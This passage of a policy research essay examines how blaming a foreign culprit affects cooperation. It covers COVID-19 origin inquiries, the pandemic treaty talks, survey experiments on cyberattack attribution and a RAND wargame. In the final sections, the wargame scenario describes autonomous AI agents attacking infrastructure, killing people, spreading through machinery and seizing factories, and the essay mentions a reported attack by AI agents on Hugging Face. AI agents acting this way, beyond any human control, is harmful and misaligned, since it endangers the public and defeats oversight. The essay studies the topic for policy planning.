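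This was possible partly because the Assembly's wording was much milder than Payne's. It asked for an impartial review of the international response and for work to identify the virus's "zoonotic" (animal) source. But that wording also gave the investigators who later went to Wuhan a mandate that assumed an animal origin.

The trade restrictions did not make Australia withdraw its call. China eased them after a new Australian government took office in 2022 and the two sides settled their cases at the World Trade Organization. But the restrictions had made the call expensive for Australia, and other countries that depend on Chinese customers presumably noticed.

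### An animal or a laboratory

Many of the earliest known patients lived near or had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild mammals. In early 2020 Chinese scientists swabbed the stalls and found the virus in the part of the market that sold those animals. Some of the same swabs contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus. In a Nature article reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 former members of a WHO advisory group conclude that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin.

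Nobody has found an infected animal, though. The authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020, and traders had cleared out the live mammals before scientists took samples. Critics also say officials looked for early cases around the market because they already suspected it, which would exaggerate its role.

The laboratory hypothesis centers on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which probably had one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. According to ODNI, its scientists combined parts of different SARS-like coronaviruses and in some projects used techniques that can leave no trace of engineering. As late as January 2019 they were experimenting with SARS-like viruses at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels, although they knew these viruses could infect people directly. In 2018 the institute was a partner in an American grant proposal to give bat coronaviruses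 a feature that helps SARS-CoV-2 enter human cells. The Pentagon's research agency rejected the proposal, and there is no evidence that anyone did the work.

ODNI found no indication that the institute held SARS-CoV-2, or a virus close enough to be its direct ancestor, before the pandemic. A direct ancestor should be more than 99% identical to SARS-CoV-2. The institute's best-known candidate, the bat virus RaTG13, is 96.2% identical, and the closest known relative, BANAL-52, is 96.8% identical. Several of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019, which some people regard as the strongest evidence for a leak. ODNI concluded that the illnesses support neither hypothesis, because the symptoms fitted many diseases and some did not fit COVID-19.

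Both hypotheses lack their essential evidence. No one has found an infected animal, which would support a natural origin, or the virus in a laboratory freezer, which would support a leak. The remaining question is which coincidence is harder to believe, that the outbreak started in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory or that its first known cluster was around a market that sold susceptible animals. I expect either would seem suspicious on its own.

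### Inquiries without the data

The WHO and China first studied the question together, with 17 international and 17 Chinese experts working in Wuhan in January and February 2021. In their report that March, the experts rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the same day that the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis enough. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, complained that the experts had not seen complete original data.

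In June the G7's leaders jointly called for a second phase that would include work in China, though they had failed to agree on a statement the year before. In July Tedros proposed audits of laboratories and markets in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice minister of health, rejected the plan and said he was "rather taken aback" that it included the laboratory hypothesis (Moritsugu, 2021, *China won't accept WHO's second phase plan to study COVID-19 origins*). *China says WHO plan to audit labs in Covid origins probe 'arrogant'* (Inquirer News, 2021) linked the proposal to growing American pressure for an investigation of the Wuhan laboratory.

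China's refusal to cooperate with the investigation is weak evidence about the origin of COVID-19, because an innocent government might refuse too. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, published in August 2021, concluded that Beijing was hindering the investigation, resisting requests for information and blaming other countries. It attributed this partly to the Chinese government's own uncertainty about where an inquiry might lead, and partly to its frustration that others were using the issue to put political pressure on it. If so, blaming China made the evidence harder to get, and the lack of evidence then prolonged the blame.

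American agencies also disagreed. In that assessment, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which pools the agencies' analysis, favoured an animal origin with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others were undecided. By 2023 the Department of Energy and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons, while the CIA and one other agency remained undecided. ODNI attributed the split largely to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports against scientific publications.

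In January 2025, the CIA changed its position and judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence, and it still considered both plausible, according to CBS News. Trump's new CIA director published the finding two days after taking office, so the timing was political. The judgement itself is harder to dismiss, because the previous administration had commissioned the review, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that the change was not based on new intelligence.

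The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025), published that April, presented the laboratory origin as established. Two of its five arguments are that the virus has a feature not found in nature and that the institute's researchers had COVID-like symptoms in autumn 2019. ODNI had already found that the illnesses did not help determine the virus's origin, and almost all the agencies thought the virus was not genetically engineered. China replied at the end of April with a government paper suggesting that the virus might have been in the United States earlier than Washington admitted.

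The WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens reported on 27 June 2025, after more than three years of work. Its main difficulty was that governments had not provided much of the information it needed (WHO, 2025). China had not supplied hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information about work and safety at its laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus also said that other governments had not let the WHO see their intelligence reports, so China's accusers were withholding evidence too, though presumably far less of it.

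The group's chair said that animal spillover was the supported hypothesis but the origin would stay inconclusive without more data. One member had resigned and three had asked to have their names removed from the report, according to Global News. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) described wide criticism of the report for breaking no new ground.

Documents released in 2026 have revealed more about American politics than about the virus. In June Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, published records that she said linked American-funded research to the Wuhan institute. She accused Anthony Fauci, a former senior US health official, of lying to Congress, which he has denied. According to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026), the intelligence agencies still had no definitive conclusion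 about the virus's origin. Part of the blame had moved from a rival state to an American official, who is easier to pursue at home.

A memo of 17 January 2025, which the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit, confirms that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured an animal origin after the CIA changed its position. Hart quotes this memo in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that argues for the laboratory hypothesis, along with an October 2023 memo in which the Council listed gaps in what it knew and wrote "No specific action planned" beside the first two. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 plan for a panel of outside experts, which suggests that some officials still considered the question open.

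Rational Ground's *A Paper Trail of Trying to Look Under Rocks*, published in the same newsletter in December 2026, described State Department emails from the last weeks of Trump's first term. On 29 December 2020 an official circulated a draft cable asking China for consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that Washington had invoked over Sverdlovsk. The emails do not show whether anyone sent the cable.

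### Two remedies in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in countries of concern (the White House named China and Iran) and in other countries with weak oversight. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The order also paused such research in the United States until officials had written stricter rules. It thus treated risky research as a hazard in American laboratories too, even though the White House blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic.

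The order probably did little to restrain China, which can pay for its own virology. American grants to the Wuhan institute had totaled only about $1.4 million, and in 2023 the Biden administration had already barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. The order placed no requirements on the Chinese government, so it could not make Chinese laboratories safer or improve warning of the next outbreak. It did ensure that American money would not fund research that led to a future accident there, a reasonable but modest aim.

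That September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that reckless experiments abroad had caused the pandemic, and proposed an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system. He gave few details, but the speech is some evidence against the view that blame only produces rivalry, since he used an accusation of negligence to argue for something close to joint limits.

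The other remedy that month was the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it and none against, with 11 abstentions. China supported it, and the United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. Under the agreement, members should strengthen surveillance, prevent infections from passing between animals and people, and improve laboratory safety. These measures are relevant whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The agreement does not provide for inspectors or ban any kind of research.

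The WHO agreement's most specific promise concerns medicines. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests, according to Rebel News. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest at affordable prices. The promise addresses a different grievance, that rich countries bought up the early vaccines. Neither the American order nor the WHO agreement sets a shared limit on dangerous experiments.

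### The unfinished annex

The agreement cannot take effect yet. Governments still have to finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and WHO describes adopting it as a critical step before countries can begin to sign. Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. Once the annex is adopted, 60 countries must also ratify the agreement.

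The disagreement is mostly between rich and poor countries. Rich countries want scientists everywhere to get new sequences quickly and without conditions. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026), an NPR report, describes how Chinese scientists posted the SARS-CoV-2 genome in early January 2020 and companies used it to develop vaccines fast. Poorer countries want a binding guarantee that they will receive products made from the samples and data they provide. Some propose a closed database for users who have signed a contract with the WHO. Rich countries accept the 20% figure but say that such conditions would slow research in an emergency.

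James Love of the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International has argued for a compromise that would leave the data open and attach the obligations to the sale of any product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a nonprofit, objects that a company which already has what it needs can refuse to sign. The official proposals are closer together than this argument suggests. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares a model from the African countries with one from the European Union. Both would use a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, existing databases and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be held, and on when the duty to share benefits begins.

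Talks in September 2026 produced little. After a two-week round that ended on 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair reported significant progress on both access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators still had no final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeated the target of May 2027, and negotiators planned three more rounds, in January, February and March.

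The origin of COVID-19 has little to do with this, so blaming China does not explain the delay, though it may have an indirect effect through the American withdrawal. The United States is now signing its own agreements with individual countries, exchanging health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told NPR that these deals are "like termites in the wood of the house". A country that has already traded its data to the United States has less to bargain with in Geneva.

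### SARS and the state of US–China relations

Sceptics would say that American policy towards China had turned hostile before 2020 and that the pandemic only provided an occasion for it. SARS is a useful test of this because China concealed that outbreak too. The first cases appeared in Guangdong in November 2002, but China did not report them to the WHO until February 2003. Officials in Beijing then hid patients from visiting WHO experts until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the true numbers that April. The government admitted that the outbreak was far larger than it had reported and dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. SARS infected about 8,000 people in some 30 countries and territories and killed 774.

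In May 2005 the World Health Assembly adopted new International Health Regulations, with both China and the United States in favour. The old rules had required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the new ones, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event might be an international emergency, whatever the disease. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them. China thus accepted rules that directly addressed its own conduct in 2003.

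As with Chernobyl, the text was partly ready before the crisis. Governments had asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995, but progress was slow until SARS. The revised regulations, adopted in 2005, helped somewhat in 2020. The WHO picked up an online notice from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it the next day, whereas during the SARS outbreak it had heard nothing official for almost three months. But even under the regulations, China did not promptly say that the virus spread between people.

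Several differences besides US-China relations could explain the milder reaction to SARS. SARS killed hundreds of people and ended within months, China changed course publicly, and scientists soon found a closely related virus in market animals. Relations also mattered. In 2003 Washington wanted Chinese help with North Korea's nuclear programme, and by 2019 it was in a trade war with Beijing. Contact between the two countries' health officials had also shrunk. In July 2019 an American epidemiologist working inside China's disease control agency left her post, which Washington was about to end. The United States therefore had one fewer source of early information when the outbreak began.

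Events in early 2020 count against the sceptic's account. The two governments signed a partial trade deal on 15 January, and Trump publicly thanked Xi for China's transparency nine days later. He began blaming China in March, as the virus spread in the United States and an election approached, but the trade deal survived. Washington tightened its controls on Huawei in May and closed the Chinese consulate in Houston in July, but it gave other reasons, and its campaign against Huawei had begun years earlier. Blame for the pandemic evidently worsened relations but did not cause most of the measures.

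The Biden years are the best evidence that poor relations and blame did not rule out common rules. Biden kept Trump's tariffs, added chip controls in 2022, and accused China of withholding critical information about the pandemic. Yet his government returned to the WHO and proposed changes to the International Health Regulations, including a 48-hour deadline for countries to answer WHO offers of help. Negotiators dropped the deadline, but in June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted weaker amendments by consensus, with the United States and China both taking part. The Trump administration rejected them in 2025. COVID-19 therefore led to new international rules, as SARS had, and the change of president explains the United States' absence from them better than any change in US conclusions about blame.

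China admitted a laboratory accident in spring 2004, when the SARS virus escaped from a virology institute in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died. The government told the WHO, worked with its investigators and punished the officials responsible, and no diplomatic crisis followed. Workers had caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan a few months earlier, so the Beijing leak was easy to see as a shared problem. Admitting a leak in Wuhan would have meant accepting responsibility for millions of deaths, with lawsuits already under way in American courts and a US president demanding that China pay. Beijing had far more reason to refuse an audit in 2021 than in 2004, whether or not there was anything to find.

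## Survey experiments on naming a foreign culprit

The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline incidents had different culprits, but they also differed in the damage done and the state of relations with Moscow, so comparing the diplomatic responses can't show how much the culprit alone mattered. Survey experiments avoid this problem. Researchers write several versions of a fictional incident, give each respondent one at random, and ask what the government should do. If two versions differ only in the culprit, or in how sure officials are about the culprit, a large difference in the answers must come from that one change.

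Political scientists have run these survey experiments mostly on cyberattacks and mostly with Americans. The results suggest that people want less retaliation when the culprit is in doubt, and that they give allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals. The experiments provide much less evidence about cooperation, because nearly all the response options were punishments.

### Whether people need a state to blame

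Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment to study how Americans would respond to cyberattacks. Respondents judged incidents assembled from randomly chosen features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents generally favoured retaliating in kind, and they accepted harsher measures as the economic damage and the number of deaths rose. They also wanted harsher retaliation when either a state agency or a terrorist group was responsible, so they may have been reacting to an organised enemy more than to a foreign government as such.

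People can want retaliation without knowing who the culprit is. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in October 2018 with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Most of them watched an invented television news report about an attack on a railway. In one version, a cyberattack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In another, a cyberattack stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Two more versions had the same outcomes but used conventional means, and a control group saw no report. The cyberattack reports did not identify the attacker. Respondents then rated their support, from 1 to 6, for cyber and missile strikes against the attacker's military and civilian targets.

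The deadly cyberattack produced about as much support for strikes as the deadly conventional attack. After the cyber theft, support was about 0.4 of a point lower. The British and Israeli samples account for most of that difference, and the Americans wanted about the same amount of retaliation whichever report they saw. The control group wanted as much retaliation as people who had seen a report of a deadly attack. A follow-up with 737 people found that respondents who had seen no report imagined an attack with many casualties. In the first hours of an AI incident, people who hear only that "an attack" has happened may likewise imagine something terrible.

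Anger explained a substantial part of the demand for strikes, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. Shandler and colleagues also cite psychological research in which angry people wanted to punish third parties who resembled the attacker. If that applies here, a government that doesn't name the culprit may not calm its public, because people may still blame the rival they usually suspect.

### How sure people need to be

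Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, expressed uncertainty about the attacker as a percentage. They asked 2,025 Americans to choose between scenarios that varied in this certainty, the form of retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate. In a typical pair, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States, or 40% certain that Britain had. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, and the researchers put the public's threshold for supporting it at about 60% certainty.

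That threshold depended on the suspect. When officials were 50% sure, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Doubt reduced support for retaliation much more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

This looks like the defender in Baliga and colleagues' model, who suspects the state that attacks more often. But in the experiment the officials supply the probability, and a competent official's 50% should already take each suspect's record into account. Respondents may not have trusted the number. Someone who thinks the officials understated the odds of China's guilt by a factor of two will turn even odds into 2 to 1, or 67%, which is over the threshold. The same person might halve the odds for Britain and get 33%. Or respondents may have accepted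 the 50% but thought that wrongly punishing China would matter less than wrongly punishing a friend. If they distrusted the number, more convincing evidence should reduce the gap between rivals and allies. If they cared less about wrongly punishing a rival, better evidence would not reduce the gap much, because they would knowingly accept a greater risk of error.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, also found that doubt reduces support for retaliation. Their experiment varied whether an attack was cyber or physical, how much harm it did, when the government attributed it, and how certain the attribution was. Covertness, their term for the certainty and timing of attribution, mattered most. For both cyber and physical attacks, support for retaliation was lower when the attack took a long time to discover or its source was uncertain. Because cyberattacks are usually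 harder to trace, this could partly explain a result they cite from Kreps and Schneider (2019), that people want less retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. It also suggests that a slow investigation should cool public anger, even if it eventually finds the culprit.

In another experiment, reported in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das (2017) found that the certainty with which a cyberattack was blamed on Russia made no appreciable difference to the response people wanted. They recruited 2,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their summary for Good Authority, *Americans are united on retaliating against Russian cyberattacks*, gives the number as 2,100 and the dates as 26 to 29 December 2016, the week Obama sanctioned Russia for interfering in the election. Every version of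 the scenario blamed Russia, citing CIA and FBI officials. Some respondents read that Russia was "probably" involved, and others that it was "almost certainly" involved. Reading that the assessment had bipartisan support raised support for sanctions, for a similar cyberattack on the perpetrator and for airstrikes by about 6% each.

Kreps and Das suggest that respondents may not have distinguished "probably" from "almost certainly", or that the information about the political parties weakened the effect. Jardine and colleagues also tested a wider range of certainty, including suspects who were probably innocent, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But governments usually express doubt in words, as American officials did about SolarWinds and the origin of COVID-19. If ordinary readers miss such distinctions, a tentative judgement against a rival could affect opinion almost as much as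 a firm one. Agreement between the parties might matter more than a slightly more confident judgement, and American politicians have never agreed about the origin of COVID-19.

### What a denial does

Accused governments usually deny responsibility, often against strong evidence. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) tests whether this works in three experiments on representative samples of Americans. Respondents read that ships had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them. For some, the evidence pointed to Iran, and for others, to Qatar. The accused country's foreign minister either claimed responsibility or denied any involvement. Respondents then rated four responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and war with an invasion. The researchers combined these ratings into an index from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning a greater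 wish to escalate.

| Accused state and evidence | Date and sample | Effect of a denial on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Iran; independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | September 2022, 954 people | Down by nearly 14 points |
| Qatar; the same evidence | September 2022, 477 people | Down by roughly half as much again |
| Iran; eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | July 2023, 492 people | Down by less than a quarter as much as in the first experiment, which fell short of the researchers' standard for significance |

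In the first experiment, a denial cut support for airstrikes by 22% and support for war by 19%. Doubt about who was responsible explained about 32% of the overall fall in the index, less concern for America's reputation explained 22%, and a weaker sense of insult explained 10%. When Qatar was the suspect, doubt explained 60% of the fall. Respondents presumably found it easier to believe a denial from a friendlier country, which fits Jardine and colleagues' finding about allies.

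Even in the third experiment, where the evidence was stronger than governments can usually provide, a denial made respondents less certain that Iran was responsible and slightly less willing to condemn or sanction it. Bloch and McManus attribute such doubt partly to distrust of governments and the media, and partly to people's habit of rejecting facts that don't suit them. They expect more doubt after cyberattacks, because the public has to rely on experts to interpret the evidence. An incident caused by AI agents would be at least as hard for most people to judge.

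Bloch and McManus report a contrary result from Pischedda and Cheon, who used a hypothetical explosion at a NATO base and found no significant difference in American support for airstrikes or war when Russia denied responsibility instead of claiming it. One possible reason is that few people want to bomb a nuclear power, whether or not it admits responsibility. Bloch and McManus chose weaker countries for their own study so that respondents would differ more about escalation, and they expect a smaller effect when the accused country is stronger. A Chinese denial might therefore make little difference to support for war, but it could still affect support for sanctions or export controls, which carry less risk.

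All three experiments compare a denial with an open admission, which governments rarely make. Bloch and McManus did not test silence or ambiguous statements, but they expect these to calm people less than a denial. On these results, the Soviet story blaming tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak probably did reduce American demands for a strong response. A denial can keep a dispute from getting worse, but it also withholds facts that other states need to prevent another accident, which can make a common remedy harder to design.

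### The culprit and the damage

Kreps and Das varied the damage as well as the certainty of attribution. In some scenarios, hackers attacked several banks, and hundreds of Americans lost $3 billion in savings or thousands lost $30 billion. In others, hackers caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants that killed hundreds or thousands and made as many ill. Support for airstrikes was about 32% higher when Americans died, by far the biggest effect in the experiment. Support for sanctions or a similar cyberattack in response did not change. Increasing the number of victims from hundreds to thousands raised support for airstrikes by less than 4%, just short of statistical significance. The comparison between banks and reactors does not isolate the effect of deaths, since a radioactive leak also frightens people for other reasons.

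Hedgecock and Sukin, by contrast, found high support for retaliation regardless of the scale of the attack. The results may differ partly because the experiments defined retaliation differently. If deaths mostly affect support for airstrikes, a measure that also covers milder responses could easily miss the effect. Leal and Musgrave's respondents did become more willing to escalate as damage and casualties rose. Deaths probably matter a good deal for military responses and much less for economic ones. Public support for export controls, an economic response, may therefore depend less on how many people an incident kills.

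Kreps and Das cannot tell whether the culprit matters more than the damage, because Russia was the culprit in every scenario. Democrats were more likely than Republicans or independents to see Russia as an enemy or unfriendly, but support for airstrikes did not differ significantly, at 33% among Democrats, 36% among Republicans and 31% among independents. Sanctions were the exception, with 90% of Democrats, 81% of Republicans and 76% of independents in favour. Disliking a rival therefore didn't make people much keener to attack it. Kreps and Das suspect that fear of nuclear escalation restrained everyone, since some respondents mentioned it in their comments.

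The method of attack can also matter when the culprit stays the same. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported a survey about the hack, which Washington blamed on Russia. Sanctions were preferred by 42% of respondents, offensive retaliation by cyber or physical means by another 42%, and a public denunciation by 9%, while 6% opposed any response. More than two thirds preferred offensive retaliation for a hypothetical Russian-sponsored "physical, in-person attack" in which the culprits stole large amounts of personal data. People evidently hold a physical intrusion against a rival more than a digital one. Unless somebody died, they would probably see an AI agent's break-in as more like a digital intrusion.

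The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *SolarWinds Hack* reports that in a January 2021 poll, at least seven in ten respondents of every political affiliation supported additional sanctions on Russia. Fewer supported cyberattacks on the Russian government's computers (48% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans), and no more than a quarter favoured attacks on civilian infrastructure. The sanctions Biden announced in April were roughly what most people already wanted. That doesn't prove that opinion influenced him, but he was under little public pressure to go further.

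### From retaliation to joint limits

In every one of these experiments the harm is a deliberate attack, and none involves an AI incident or a disease. They vary how firmly people believe the act was hostile, or which party they attribute it to, but never replace that explanation with negligence or a shared hazard, which are among the most relevant alternatives. In Georgia Tech's account, people took an incident at a Florida water plant for a major cyberattack, when an employee had made a mistake. Studies of attacks alone can't show what respondents want after each explanation, or whether they change their minds when the second replaces the first. We can also learn little from them about COVID-19, where the main accusation against China is negligence.

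The response options are a bigger problem. Respondents could support condemnation, sanctions, cyberattacks, airstrikes or war, but not a treaty, an incident channel or a joint investigation. The option closest to restraint, in Kreps and Das's survey, was to gather more information before acting. Less support for airstrikes does not imply more support for joint limits, because a respondent may want the government to do nothing. Someone who wants sanctions may also want talks, as Biden did in April 2021. If blame made people both angrier at a rival and keener on a binding agreement, these surveys would record only the anger.

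Researchers could address the missing question with an experiment on the fictional blackout. Three groups would read about the same power cut, each with a different cause: a hostile act, negligence or a shared hazard. All three would then rate export controls, faster AI development at home and a joint limit with the rival. If about half of respondents favoured the joint limit, the researchers would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual significance level. That makes about 4,700 in all, more than twice the size of Kreps and Das's sample. A further group could read that investigators were only 60% sure, to separate the effect of the culprit from that of doubt.

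Any such experiment would still be hypothetical. Respondents read a few sentences, know or suspect that the story is invented, and bear none of the consequences of the war they choose. After a real incident, they would hear politicians and the accused government argue about it for weeks. Shandler and colleagues used television reports, which were more realistic than a written paragraph, but their respondents also answered immediately. The real SolarWinds hack drew less support for offensive retaliation than the invented in-person theft. The difference in method is the more obvious explanation, but the fact that only the hack had really happened may also have contributed.

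The conclusions are also limited because all the respondents were American. Bloch and McManus hope that their results apply abroad, because the effect of a denial did not vary consistently with respondents' hawkishness, nationalism or trust in others. Only three of 15 tests for such differences in support for escalation were statistically significant, and they followed no pattern. But Chinese citizens could easily react differently when another government accuses theirs, and their reaction is just as important for an agreement between the two countries. A false accusation might make them less willing to accept joint limits.

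Officials make the decisions, but Kreps and Das argue that public opinion can still influence them after a cyberattack, because attribution takes time and there is no settled rule for how to respond. Leaders may therefore know the public mood before they act. But officials see more evidence than the public, so a denial may sway them less. Bloch and McManus expect them to care at least as much as the public about reputation and insult. Unlike most survey respondents, officials also know what a treaty would require their country to give up and whether the rival kept the last one. Crisis exercises show more directly how such people choose.

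## Crisis exercises in which the culprit is unknown, a rival state or an AI

In a crisis exercise, a small group plays the officials who would handle an emergency. The organisers describe what has happened, the players argue about what to do, and observers take notes. Unlike survey respondents, the players can ask for evidence, hear from colleagues who know what each remedy would involve, and propose remedies of their own, including cooperation with a rival. But each session produces a single conversation among a dozen or so people, which is hard to generalise from.

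The exercise closest to the fictional blackout is Robot Insurgency, which the American research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025. Players faced a cyberattack that might have come from China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that the players wanted incompatible responses depending on who they thought was responsible. This is probably the most direct evidence that how people interpret an AI incident affects how they want to respond. But no group had to respond to a finding that China was guilty, because in every run the culprit turned out to be an AI.

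### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario was set in the near future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

When the players convene, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and prevent more attacks.

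A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer-controlled machinery around the world and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. The players recommend new steps and review the ones they chose a week earlier. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 resembled this scenario on a much smaller scale.

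The four groups were quite different from each other.

| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of people with government experience. RAND invited current officials from the intelligence agencies and the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations.

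Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts who had watched them searched the notes for the judgements that the players' decisions depended on. Smith and colleagues therefore report which arguments came up, and often in how many runs, but not how many players held each view. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

### Opposite remedies

Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading. They thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close collaboration at the same time, so in every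 run several players wanted the government to invest in attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

A mistake would do unusual harm here, because a president who mobilised against China in the first week would need Beijing's help in the second. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender who gains 0.25 from a correct strike and loses 0.75 from a mistaken one needs to be 75% sure before striking. Suppose that the only other suspect is a rogue AI, and that she would also lose China's help, worth 1 to her (an invented value), if she hit China by mistake. Her loss from a mistake rises to 1.75, so she needs to be more than 87.5% sure, which is a lot to expect of investigators in the first week.

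The more severe the response, the harder it is to combine with cooperation. The players had a military mobilisation in mind, which would make it very hard to ask China for anything. Sanctions leave more room for cooperation, as Biden's dealings with Putin in April 2021 showed. But after 26 deaths, an American president would face more pressure to use force than Biden did over SolarWinds.

The suspects can also overlap, for example if Chinese spies launched the agents and lost control of them. The players seem to have seen this problem, because they wanted a way to find out who had made or owned the agents and whether the attack was accidental. But the scenario never included a rogue AI with a Chinese owner, so the exercise doesn't test the negligence reading or show whether the players would still have asked for Beijing's help in that case.

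The cooperation they wanted was also limited. In all four runs, players thought a back channel to China for incidents involving rogue AI would help, and that the two governments should set it up beforehand so that both would be familiar with the threat. Smith and colleagues list many capabilities and plans that players asked for, but no treaty restricting AI development. In every run, at least some players also wanted a plan for continuing AI research during a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Learning that an AI was responsible thus gave these players a reason to develop the technology faster. This isn't racing in the strict sense, since the opponent is a machine, but Chinese officials might find it hard to distinguish from racing against China.

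The shared danger also did not make the players trust China more. They worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter that. This matches the worked game, where a shared-hazard finding leaves trust unchanged. One group also warned that a rogue AI on this scale would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A line to Beijing would be of little use if it ran over the same networks.

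### Steps that suit any culprit

The players also looked for "no-regret" options, their term for steps they could take before anyone knew who was responsible. They would strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command networks, and isolate data centres that the attack might have compromised. They would also draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

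The players doubted that the government could carry out these measures. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and in every run they questioned whether a large-scale shutdown was feasible. The government would depend on the companies that make and operate the machines, and many of those companies may be foreign. Players were also unsure how much economic and social damage their emergency measures would do, though they would regret that damage less than attacking the wrong country.

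Defences could also reduce the pressure to blame someone early. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses, so a government that expected to withstand the next attack could presumably wait for better evidence. This is a stronger reason to prepare than the convenience of having a plan, because it means ordinary computer security could reduce the risk of a mistaken war.

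Someone must have the authority to act before the facts are known. In *Inverted Rook* (2026), a RAND video about a wargame in which American infrastructure is attacked during a war abroad, the researcher Ian Mitch says that officials may not know at first whether several disruptions have a common cause or who is responsible. He recommends settling in advance what the federal government may do. Otherwise it could hold back, as it does in ordinary disasters, where state and local agencies respond first.

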